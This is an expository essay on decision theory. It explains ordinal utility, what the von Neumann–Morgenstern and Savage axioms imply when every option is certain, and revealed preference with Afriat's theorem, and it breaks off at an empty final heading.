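# Expected Utility Without Lotteries: What the Axioms Say About Choice Under Certainty

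## What does it mean to represent preferences by a utility function?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible result and ranks each option by the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the option makes each result. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They started from preferences between gambles, without assuming that people have utilities in their heads, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function.

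Many choices involve no gamble, or none that the chooser takes into account. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calls this "decision under certainty" and treats it with a separate theory, utility without probabilities. Utility numbers carry less information in this theory than in expected utility theory, because they represent only the order of the chooser's preferences.

### Rankings

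An outcome is a possible result of choice, described as fully as the agent cares about. We write x ≽ y when the agent finds x at least as good as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

The relation ≽ is complete if, for any outcomes x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. The running example has three outcomes, A, B and C, with A ≻ B ≻ C. These could be tea, coffee and milk, the drinks in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

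Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of alternatives, the respondent ticks "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "equally desirable". The questionnaire has no box for "much better", so the model leaves out intensity of preference. They gave such a questionnaire to about 1,300 people, with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% answered without violating transitivity, and the median respondent ranked six of the 84 possible sets of three packages inconsistently. Listing a package's features in a different order changed some answers. A weak order therefore idealises real people's preferences, though Osborne and Rubinstein add that people tend to be embarrassed by such inconsistencies and revise them.

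Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires a weak order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is automatic because the agent has to choose something, but if preference is a judgement, the agent may have no judgement to report. Transitivity is also open to question when it is applied to indifference. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is the ideal sum for a project and prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between either sum and $1,080. These attitudes don't seem foolish, yet no weak order allows them. The results below assume a weak order.

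### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function u represents a ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If the set of outcomes is finite, we can build such a function by setting u(x) to the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, including x itself. In the example, A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1.

To prove that counting always works, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as. Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose x ≽ y fails. Completeness then gives y ≻ x. By transitivity, y's count includes everything in x's count, and it also includes y itself, which x's count does not. So u(y) > u(x). Conversely, any preference that numbers represent must be complete and transitive, because the relation "at least as large as" between numbers is. A preference over finitely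 many outcomes therefore has a utility function if and only if it is a weak order.

Osborne and Rubinstein instead build their function by removing the worst outcomes and scoring them 1, then removing the worst of those that remain and scoring them 2, and so on. This gives A, B and C the same scores as counting does, but the two methods can differ when there are ties. If a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d, counting gives a, b, c and d scores of 4, 3, 3 and 1, while Osborne and Rubinstein's method gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. The gap between c and d is twice the gap between a and b under counting but equal to it under their method, even though the agent's preferences are the same.

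Neither method is mistaken, because the sizes of the gaps mean nothing. Let f be any strictly increasing function, one for which a larger input always gives a larger output. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x ≽ y, so f(u) represents the ranking as well as u did. And there are no other representations. If u and w both represent the ranking, send each value u(x) to w(x). Outcomes with equal u are tied, so they have equal w, and a higher u always goes with a higher w. The map is a strictly increasing transformation. Three of the infinitely many functions for the example are:

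| Function | A | B | C | Gap from A to B, divided by gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | 100 | 0 | −8 | 12.5 |
| u₃ | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1/9 |

A utility function of this kind is ordinal, which means that only the order of its values is meaningful. If the values were read as measures of feeling, u₂ would imply that B is barely better than C, and u₃ would imply that B is nearly as good as A. The ranking supports neither conclusion.

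Economists reached the same view through the study of consumer demand. Early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that the only secure basis for statements about utility is what people choose, and a choice of tea over coffee shows which a person ranks higher but not by how much. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt consumer theory on that basis. A consumer with a fixed budget buys the affordable bundle that ranks highest, and every utility function that represents the same ranking has its maximum at that bundle. Demand for two goods depends on the rate at which the consumer would swap one for the other, which is the ratio of their marginal utilities, (∂u/∂x)/(∂u/∂y). Replacing u with f(u), where f has a positive slope, multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor f′(u), which cancels and leaves the ratio unchanged. Hicks and Allen also introduced the labels "ordinal"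 and "cardinal" utility, as Fishburn (2018) records in *Utility Theory and Decision Theory*. By the 1950s few economists still defended the older idea of measurable utility. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

### When a ranking has no utility function

The common claim that every consistent ranking has a utility function is true when the set of outcomes is finite or countable, meaning that the outcomes can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. If the list is infinite, x may be at least as good as infinitely many outcomes, so we weight the outcomes instead of counting them. We give x₁ the weight 1/2, x₂ the weight 1/4, x₃ the weight 1/8 and so on, and let u(x) be the total weight of the outcomes that x is at least as good as. No total exceeds 1, and the earlier proof works unchanged. Fishburn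 proves the result differently, taking the outcomes one at a time and giving each new one a number that fits its place among those already numbered.

A complete and transitive ranking of an uncountable set may have no utility function that represents it. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic ranking of points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the point with the larger first coordinate and looks at the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose a utility function u represented it. For each x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and we can pick a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers) between them. If a > b, the agent prefers even (a, 0) to (b, 1), so the rational picked for a is greater than the one picked for b. Every x therefore gets a different rational, which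 is impossible because the rationals are countable and the numbers between 0 and 1 are not. This proof is from Osborne and Rubinstein, who credit the counterexample to a 1954 footnote by the economist Gérard Debreu.

A preference that puts one consideration absolutely first can still have a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a filmgoer in a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns who wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. This preference is lexicographic too, but the function 50 × row − column + 1 represents it, scoring the 2,000 seats from 1 to 2,000. The square fails because it has uncountably many columns, each of which would need its own interval of the number line. Fishburn gives the exact condition. With tied outcomes treated as one, a weak order has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Z of outcomes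 such that, whenever x ≻ y and neither is in Z, some z in Z has x ≻ z ≻ y.

That condition is hard to check by eye, and economists more often use a sufficient condition from Debreu's 1954 work. A preference is continuous in Debreu's sense if small changes in the outcomes never abruptly reverse it. More exactly, for every x, the set of outcomes at least as good as x and the set of outcomes that x is at least as good as are both closed, meaning that each contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. Debreu proved that every complete, transitive and continuous preference on a subset of Euclidean space (and on many more general spaces) has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous. The points (1/2 + 1/n, 0) are all preferred to (1/2, 1/2), however large n is, but their limit (1/2, 0) is ranked below it. Continuity guarantees that a utility function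 exists but does not determine its scale, since any continuous, strictly increasing transformation of Debreu's function is also a continuous utility function for the same preference.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal utilities give no guidance when chance is involved. Suppose an agent can choose between B for certain and a coin toss that yields A or C. Under u₁, the coin toss has an average utility of 2, the same as B, so the agent is indifferent. Under u₂, the average is 46 and B has 0, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Under u₃, the average is 5 and B has 9, so the agent prefers B. The choice differs even though all three functions represent the same ranking equally well. An agent that averages utilities therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes to determine which numbers to average.

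Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the extra information in preferences over lotteries. A lottery p is a probability distribution over outcomes, with p(z) the probability of outcome z. A sure option is the special case that yields one outcome with probability 1. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives each outcome z the probability αp(z) + (1 − α)q(z). It amounts to playing p with probability α and q otherwise. The VNM axioms are four conditions on preferences over all such lotteries:

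- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: the comparisons form a consistent order. If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there is an α strictly between 0 and 1 with q ~ αp + (1 − α)r.
- Independence: mixing the same thing into both sides of a comparison does not change it. For all p, q and r, and every α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

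The VNM continuity axiom concerns probabilities, whereas Debreu's continuity condition concerns outcomes that lie close together. Some people reject the VNM axiom because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Experiments give stronger evidence against independence. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 7,932 students to choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for sure. Mixing each option in the second question with a 75% chance of nothing produces the options in the first, so independence requires matching answers. Yet 44% chose the 20% chance of $4,000 in the first question and the sure $3,000 in the second.

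The theorem has two parts. Existence: for a finite set of outcomes, preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function v on outcomes such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(z)v(z) ≥ Σ q(z)v(z),

where each sum runs over all outcomes z. This v is the VNM utility. Uniqueness: another function w does the same job if and only if w = av + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

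The proof that the axioms suffice also shows how to measure v. Let v equal 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. For any outcome z in between, continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between z and some lottery over the best and worst outcomes, and independence implies that only one probability of the best outcome makes this true. That probability is v(z). By independence, the agent is also indifferent between a lottery p and the lottery formed by replacing each outcome in p with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. The new lottery gives the best outcome with probability Σ p(z)v(z) and the worst otherwise, and the agent prefers a higher probability of the best. For example, if an agent ranks A over B over C and is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then v(B) = 3/4. Another agent with the same ranking might have v(B) = 1/4, yet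 both would make the same choices among the three sure options.

### Scales

What the numbers on a scale mean depends on which changes to them preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, the numbers carry only order, so any strictly increasing change preserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that Mohs' scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8, which means that topaz scratches talc, not that it is eight times as hard. For length, only the unit is conventional, so a pencil that is half as long as a ruler in centimetres is also half as long in inches.

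Everyday temperature lies between these cases. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both unit and zero point, with F = 1.8C + 32. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. Such a scale is called an interval scale, and utility measured on one, as VNM utility is, is cardinal. If C is set at 1 and A at 5, instead of 0 and 1, the agent who was indifferent at 3/4 now has B at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from C to A.

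The function v is unique, up to unit and zero, only because we require its average to represent preferences over lotteries. Cubing every lottery's expected utility keeps the lotteries in the right order, but the results are no longer averages of values assigned to the outcomes. When the options are certain, each average has a single term, so the requirement is only that v put the options in the right order.

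## What is left of the expected-utility axioms when every option is certain?

The VNM axioms apply to every lottery, including sure options. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that when an agent is certain where each option leads, the requirement to maximise expected utility reduces to maximising utility, which means choosing whatever the agent ranks first. To see what happens to the axioms, we can keep only the cases of each axiom where every lottery is a sure option.

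### The axioms one at a time

We write x both for an outcome and for the sure option that yields it. Completeness and transitivity apply unchanged, and together they make the ranking of outcomes a weak order.

Independence loses all its content. The axiom compares a mixture of p and r with a mixture of q and r, where p and q each have probability α in their mixture. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, both mixtures are certain only when p, q and r all yield the same outcome x, and the axiom then reduces to "x ≽ x if and only if x ≽ x". If α = 1, which the axiom also allows, nothing is mixed in and it reduces to "p ≽ q if and only if p ≽ q". No agent could violate either statement. The students who violated independence in Osborne and Rubinstein's survey could do so only because three of their four options were gambles.

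Continuity can't be stated when every option is certain. The axiom is that if p ≻ q ≻ r, some proper mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. But if p and r are sure options and the agent prefers p to r, they must yield different outcomes, so every proper mixture of them is a gamble. *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) uses a common alternative, the Archimedean axiom, which requires one proper mixture of p and r to be better than q and another to be worse. This axiom can't be stated either, because those mixtures are also gambles.

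Other versions of the axioms are no more useful when every option is certain. In the textbook *Game Theory*, Bonanno (2015) assumes that every outcome is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Without gambles, the only such lotteries are the best and worst outcomes themselves. Every outcome would then have to tie with one of the two, so an agent that ranks tea above coffee above milk would violate the axiom even though its preferences are orderly. Bonanno's version of independence allows us to replace a prize in a lottery with anything the agent finds equally good. Without gambles, this reduces to the tautology that if x ~ y, then x ~ y.

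### Every utility function for the ranking belongs to some coherent agent

Checking the axioms one at a time is not enough, because the four together might exclude a ranking of sure options that no single axiom excludes. We can rule this out by showing that an agent with any ranking of outcomes that has a utility function could also have preferences over gambles that satisfy all four axioms.

Let u be any function that represents the ranking. For each lottery p with finitely many prizes, define

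U(p) = Σ p(z)u(z),

and suppose the agent prefers lotteries with higher U. For a sure option the sum has one term, so U(x) = u(x) and the agent ranks outcomes exactly as before. Completeness and transitivity hold, as they do for any preference that numbers represent.

The other two axioms follow from the way U treats mixtures. If we multiply each probability in a mixture by u(z) and add up, we get

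U(αp + (1 − α)r) = αU(p) + (1 − α)U(r).

For independence, apply this formula to the mixture of p with r and to the mixture of q with r, and subtract. The terms in r cancel and leave α(U(p) − U(q)). Since α is positive, this has the same sign as U(p) − U(q), so the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranks p and q. For continuity, suppose p ≻ q ≻ r, so that U(p) > U(q) > U(r). Let

α = (U(q) − U(r)) / (U(p) − U(r)).

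This number lies strictly between 0 and 1, and putting it into the formula gives the mixture of p and r the value U(q). All four axioms therefore hold. The proof uses lotteries with finitely many prizes because their averages are always finite. If u is unbounded, a lottery with infinitely many prizes could have an infinite average.

Every ordinal representation is therefore the VNM utility of some agent that satisfies the four axioms. The three functions in the earlier table, which gave A, B and C the values (3, 2, 1), (100, 0, −8) and (10, 9, 0), belong to three such agents. All three prefer A to B and B to C. But they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C only when the probability of A is 1/2, 2/27 and 9/10 respectively.

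An agent that violates the axioms can also have the same ranking. Bonanno describes a survey that the economist Maurice Allais conducted in 1952 among people with good training in probability. Most of them preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let the utility of $5 million be 1, that of nothing be 0, and that of $1 million be m. The first preference requires 0.89 > 0.90m, so m is less than 89/90. The second requires m > 0.89 + 0.10m, so m is more than 89/90, and no value of m satisfies both. Yet respondents with both preferences, if they prefer more money to less, rank the three sums as an expected-utility maximiser would. An observer who saw them choose only between sure sums would have no evidence that they violate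 independence.

An agent may have preferences about gambles that it never gets to act on. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent has a VNM utility, but nobody could work out that utility from the agent's choices among sure options. If the agent has no preferences about gambles, it has no VNM utility.

### How much the ranking leaves open

If n outcomes have no ties, we can fix the utility scale by giving the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The other n − 2 outcomes can have any values between 0 and 1 that preserve their order. Each choice of values gives different preferences over lotteries, because no two of the resulting utility functions are related by a positive affine transformation. No values are free with two outcomes, one is free with three, and eight are free with ten. Learning the order of those eight middle outcomes rules out all but one of 40,320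 possible orders, but it does not fix any of their values.

One of Bonanno's exercises shows what fixing them involves. Jane has consistent preferences over lotteries with five possible prizes, and two functions represent those preferences:

| | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₄ | o₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 44 | 170 | −10 | 26 | 98 |
| V | 32 | 95 | 5 | 23 | 59 |
| Either one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

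Halving U and adding 10 gives V, so the two functions agree after rescaling. Jane's preferences over lotteries determine the middle values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If we knew only how she ranks the five prizes, the values 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01 would fit just as well.

For three outcomes, we can compare two agents that both rank A over B over C but give B very different values:

| Options | Choice if v(B) = 0.1 | Choice if v(B) = 0.9 |
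|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| A or C | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| A, B or C | A | A |
| B, or a fair coin toss for A or C | the coin toss | B |

The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for both agents, so the agent with v(B) = 0.1 prefers the toss and the agent with v(B) = 0.9 prefers B. A gamble that yields A with probability π and C otherwise has an expected utility of π, so an agent prefers B for certain whenever v(B) is greater than π. The two agents therefore disagree about whether B is better than the gamble whenever π is between 0.1 and 0.9, even though they rank the sure options the same way.

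The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of the same kind. A walker would most like to be dry without an umbrella, next to be dry while carrying one, and least of all to be wet. One utility function assigns these outcomes 10, 5 and 0, and another assigns them 8, 4 and 2. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, and leaving it gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility on the first function, by 5 to 4, but leaving it does on the second, by 4.4 to 4. The recommendations differ because, when both functions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the middle outcome has the value 1/2 on the first and 1/3 on the second, and the 40% chance of the best outcome lies between these values. If the walker knew for certain whether it would rain, the best choice would be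 the same on both functions.

A ranking of outcomes does settle some choices between gambles. Suppose that, for every outcome x, lottery p gives at least as high a probability as q of getting x or something better, and for some x a higher one. Then p stochastically dominates q. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) interprets this relation as unanimity: p is at least as good as q in this sense exactly when every expected-utility maximiser with the given ranking finds it so. To see why, list the outcomes from best to worst as x₁, ..., xₙ, and let Pₖ and Qₖ be the probabilities that p and q yield xₖ or better. The expected utility of p minus that of q is then

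Σ (v(xₖ) − v(xₖ₊₁))(Pₖ − Qₖ),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The ranking guarantees that every gap v(xₖ) − v(xₖ₊₁) is positive, and it guarantees nothing else about the gaps. If Pₖ is never below Qₖ and is sometimes above it, the sum is positive whatever the gaps are. If Pₖ is below Qₖ for some k, we can make that one gap so much larger than the others that the sum is negative. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) applies the result to a planner who allocates things by lottery and knows only how each person ranks them. The planner can be sure that someone prefers one lottery to another only when the first stochastically dominates the second.

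In another of Bonanno's exercises, Rachel ranks an internship at the White House first, then a week's holiday in Europe, then $800, then a concert ticket. One lottery gives her these prizes with probabilities 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and another with probabilities 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 and 0. Her ranking alone is enough to choose the second lottery, which dominates the first because it gives her a better chance of the internship (20% against 12.5%), of the holiday or better (80% against 37.5%), and of at least the $800 (100% against 75%). Bonanno also provides enough information about her attitudes to gambles to fix the utility of the holiday at 0.8 and of the $800 at 0.5. The lotteries then have expected utilities of 0.5125 and 0.78, but the choice doesn't require these numbers. Dominance doesn't settle the choice between B for certain and the coin toss between A and C, because the toss gives a better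 chance of A but a worse chance of at least B.

### The one demand that remains

The extension proof assumed that the ranking has a utility function. On a finite or countable set of outcomes every weak order has one, so the VNM axioms require only completeness and transitivity of the ranking of sure options. On an uncountable set they also require that the ranking have a utility function. Fishburn's *Expected utility* states the VNM theorem for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from any set of outcomes, however large. An agent that satisfies the axioms over all these lotteries therefore has a VNM utility v, and v also represents its ranking of sure options. This excludes the lexicographic ranking of points in a square, which has no utility function. Together with the extension proof, this shows that a ranking of sure options is compatible with the four axioms if and only if it has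 a utility function.

No axiom, restricted to sure options, excludes the lexicographic ranking. A conflict appears only when we extend the ranking to lotteries. Suppose the agent compares two lotteries by the average of the first coordinate and, if those are equal, by the average of the second. This rule agrees with the lexicographic ranking of sure options and satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but it violates continuity. The agent ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1) and (0, 1) above (0, 0), so continuity requires some proper mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 0) to be exactly as good as (0, 1). But every such mixture is better than (0, 1), because any chance of (1, 0) raises the average of the first coordinate above zero.

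If those three points were the only outcomes, the agent could satisfy the axioms by using a different rule for gambles, one that gives (0, 1) any value between those of the other two, but no rule satisfies them when the outcomes are the whole square. An observer could never detect the problem from finitely many choices among sure options, because a utility function can represent the lexicographic ranking of any finite set of points.

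### Savage's theory with one state of the world

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and the agent does not know which state is the true one. Under certainty there is only one state, so each act leads to a single outcome, and choosing an act is the same as choosing an outcome.

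Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out six of Savage's axioms for acts with finitely many outcomes. With one state, the only events are the one that is certain to happen and the one that cannot happen, and the axioms reduce as follows:

| Axiom | In general | With one state |
|---|---|---|
| P1, weak ordering | The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive | The agent's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive |
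| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts share an outcome on some event, changing that shared outcome does not alter which act the agent prefers | Trivially true |
| P3, monotonicity | A better outcome on an event that matters to the agent makes the act better | Trivially true |
| P4, independence of beliefs from tastes | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes | Trivially true |
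| P5, nontriviality | The agent strictly prefers some outcome to another | Unchanged |
| P6, event continuity | If one act is better than another, the agent can divide the states into events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them does not reverse the preference | False whenever P5 holds |

P4, for example, holds because the agent would always rather bet on a certain event than on an impossible one, whatever the prizes. P6 fails because a single state cannot be divided. If the agent prefers f to g, and we change the outcome of f in that state to the outcome of g, f becomes g. P6 would then require the agent to prefer g to itself. The problem is not limited to one state, since P5 and P6 together require infinitely many states, an observation by Savage cited in the LessWrong post *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima*.

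Savage's theorem therefore does not apply to choice under certainty. P6 is sufficient but not necessary for an expected-utility representation, and one still exists here. The single state has probability 1, so the expected utility of an act is the utility of its outcome, and any function that represents the ranking works. So no replacement for P6 could make the utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation when the agent strictly ranks three or more outcomes.

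Abdellaoui and Wakker's own version of the theorem, which allows some finite sets of states, illustrates this. It replaces P6 with two weaker conditions. The first is that there is no infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that all matter to the agent, which is true with one state. The second is solvability. Suppose an act is worse than g if it yields milk on some event and better than g if it yields tea there. Solvability requires that the event can be split, with tea on one part and milk on the other, so that the act is exactly as good as g. With one state, the act can only yield tea for certain or milk for certain. If g yields coffee, and the agent ranks coffee strictly between tea and milk, neither is as good as g. Solvability therefore holds only if the agent has no more than two levels of preference. In that case the theorem applies and utility is unique up to unit and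 zero point. This agrees with the earlier count, since n − 2 is zero with two ranked outcomes.

Other theories handle finite sets of states by adding structure elsewhere. Gul (1992), in *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, relies mainly on continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom. Fishburn describes a popular approach, due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an act assigns each state a lottery instead of an outcome. With one state, such an act is a lottery, and the theory becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which gets its scale from the lotteries.

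Savage's theory becomes easier to accept in one respect. Thoma reports that its most controversial assumption is that, for every outcome, some act produces that outcome in every state. This implies, for example, that some act would make her very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. Under certainty there is only one state, so every act trivially produces the same outcome in every state.

### Absolutely and relatively cardinal utility

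Savage warned against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", a remark John Quiggin quotes in *Expected utility*. Many economists did confuse the two. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount that after the war some thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had restored the measurable utility of the nineteenth century, some thought they had found a new kind of cardinal utility, and others thought their utility was really ordinal; in 1958 William Baumol wrote of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

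Baccelli and Mongin trace much of the dispute to a failure to distinguish absolute from relative cardinality. They call a utility function absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine transformation without any further condition, and relatively cardinal if it is unique in this way only within a given format of representation. VNM utility is relatively cardinal, and its format requires the value of a lottery to be the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

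To see that the format matters, suppose an agent's VNM utility is 5 for A, 3.4 for B and 1 for C. The coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers B. Squaring the expected utility of every option gives 9 for the coin toss and 11.56 for B, so B still ranks higher. No choice can change, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. (It might not preserve the order of negative numbers, since −2 is less than 1 but its square is greater.) The agent's preferences over lotteries are only a ranking, so the numbers assigned to whole lotteries are ordinal too.

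The squared function gives the sure options A, B and C the values 25, 11.56 and 1. The gap from C to B is larger than the gap from B to A on the original scale, but smaller on the squared scale. Both functions describe the agent's choices among lotteries perfectly, so those choices alone do not determine which gap is larger. The requirement that a lottery's value be the average of its prizes' values singles out the original scale. If we square the prizes' values first and then average them, the coin toss gets 13, more than B's 11.56, so we describe a different agent, who prefers the coin toss to B.

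When every option is certain, there is nothing to average, so squaring utilities before taking the expectation gives the same result as squaring afterward. If preferences are represented by expected utility, VNM utility is therefore cardinal over lotteries but only ordinal when every option is certain.

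## Which behaviour does a ranking of sure options still rule out?

A single choice among sure options always fits some ranking. If an agent takes tea when coffee and milk are also available, any ranking with tea at the top explains the choice. Conflicts can arise only when the same options come up again. If an agent takes tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea, and each choice reflects a strict preference, then no ranking of the three drinks fits its choices.

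With ten options, a ranking rules out nearly every pattern of pairwise choices. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one option from every pair. Only 3,628,800 of these patterns, about one in ten million, match a ranking without ties. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would almost certainly produce a cycle.

If we allow indifference, the restriction disappears. An agent that finds all three drinks equally good might take either drink from any pair. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, point out that complete indifference can explain any finite set of pairwise choices, so they read every choice as a strict preference. Economists who study consumers use prices to detect strict preference, which is less arbitrary.

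### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from purchases alone, an approach economists call revealed preference. Suppose we observe a consumer on several occasions, and on occasion t the consumer buys the bundle xₜ at prices pₜ. The cost of a bundle x at prices p is p·x.

If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more than xₜ, the consumer could have bought it but chose xₜ, which directly reveals that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. If xₛ would have cost strictly less, the choice reveals a strict preference, provided that the consumer's preferences are locally nonsatiated, meaning that close to every bundle there is another the consumer likes better. Some affordable bundle close to xₛ was then better than xₛ. The consumer found xₜ at least as good as that bundle, and therefore strictly better than xₛ.

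Direct comparisons can form chains. If xₜ is directly revealed at least as good as xₛ, and xₛ at least as good as xᵣ, then xₜ is revealed at least as good as xᵣ, even if the consumer never bought xₜ when xᵣ was affordable. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if xₜ is revealed at least as good as xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ did not cost less than xₛ when the consumer bought xₛ. GARP therefore rules out any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict.

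Two purchases are enough to violate GARP. In this example, a bundle (1, 2) is one packet of tea and two of coffee, and prices (1, 2) are 1 for tea and 2 for coffee.

| Prices | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Consumer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

The consumer first spends 5 on (1, 2) when (2, 1) costs only 4, which reveals a strict preference for (1, 2). When the prices change, the consumer spends 5 on (2, 1) when (1, 2) costs only 4, which reveals the opposite preference. No utility function can represent both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

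Swapping the purchases removes the violation. If the consumer buys (2, 1) at the first prices and (1, 2) at the second, each purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would cost 5. Neither bundle is affordable when the consumer buys the other, so the purchases reveal no preference between them.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP excludes everything that needs excluding. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some locally nonsatiated utility function ranks each purchased bundle at least as high as every other bundle that the consumer could then afford. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an intermediate step that makes the theorem easy to apply. GARP holds exactly when we can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for all s and t,

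uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is a rate for converting money into utility. In the example with the violation, the other bundle cost 1 less than the one the consumer bought on each occasion, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. After the swap, the other bundle costs 1 more each time, so the right-hand sides become λ₁ and λ₂. Both inequalities then hold if, for example, u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

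Once we have such numbers, we can define a utility function for all bundles:

U(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle x that was affordable on occasion t has pₜ·(x − xₜ) ≤ 0, so its utility is at most uₜ, which makes the consumer's purchase optimal. For the swapped purchases, adding 4 to U gives the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where x is the amount of tea and y the amount of coffee. With 4 to spend at prices (1, 2), the consumer can't get a utility above 4, and (2, 1) gives exactly 4.

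This U is continuous, increasing and concave. Concave means that the utility of the average of two bundles is always at least the average of their utilities. U is concave because it is the smallest of several linear functions, and the theorem guarantees a concave function whenever any locally nonsatiated function fits the purchases, so the concavity is not evidence about the consumer.

Suppose an agent dislikes mixtures. Its utility from x packets of tea and y packets of coffee is x² + y², so it prefers four packets of either drink to two of each (16 against 8). Whenever the prices differ, it spends all its money on the cheaper drink. An agent with the concave utility x + y does the same, even though it is indifferent between four packets of tea and two of each. Purchases at unequal prices therefore cannot tell the two agents apart. Purchases at equal prices cannot either, because the second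 agent would then be willing to buy whatever the first one buys.

### Measuring a violation

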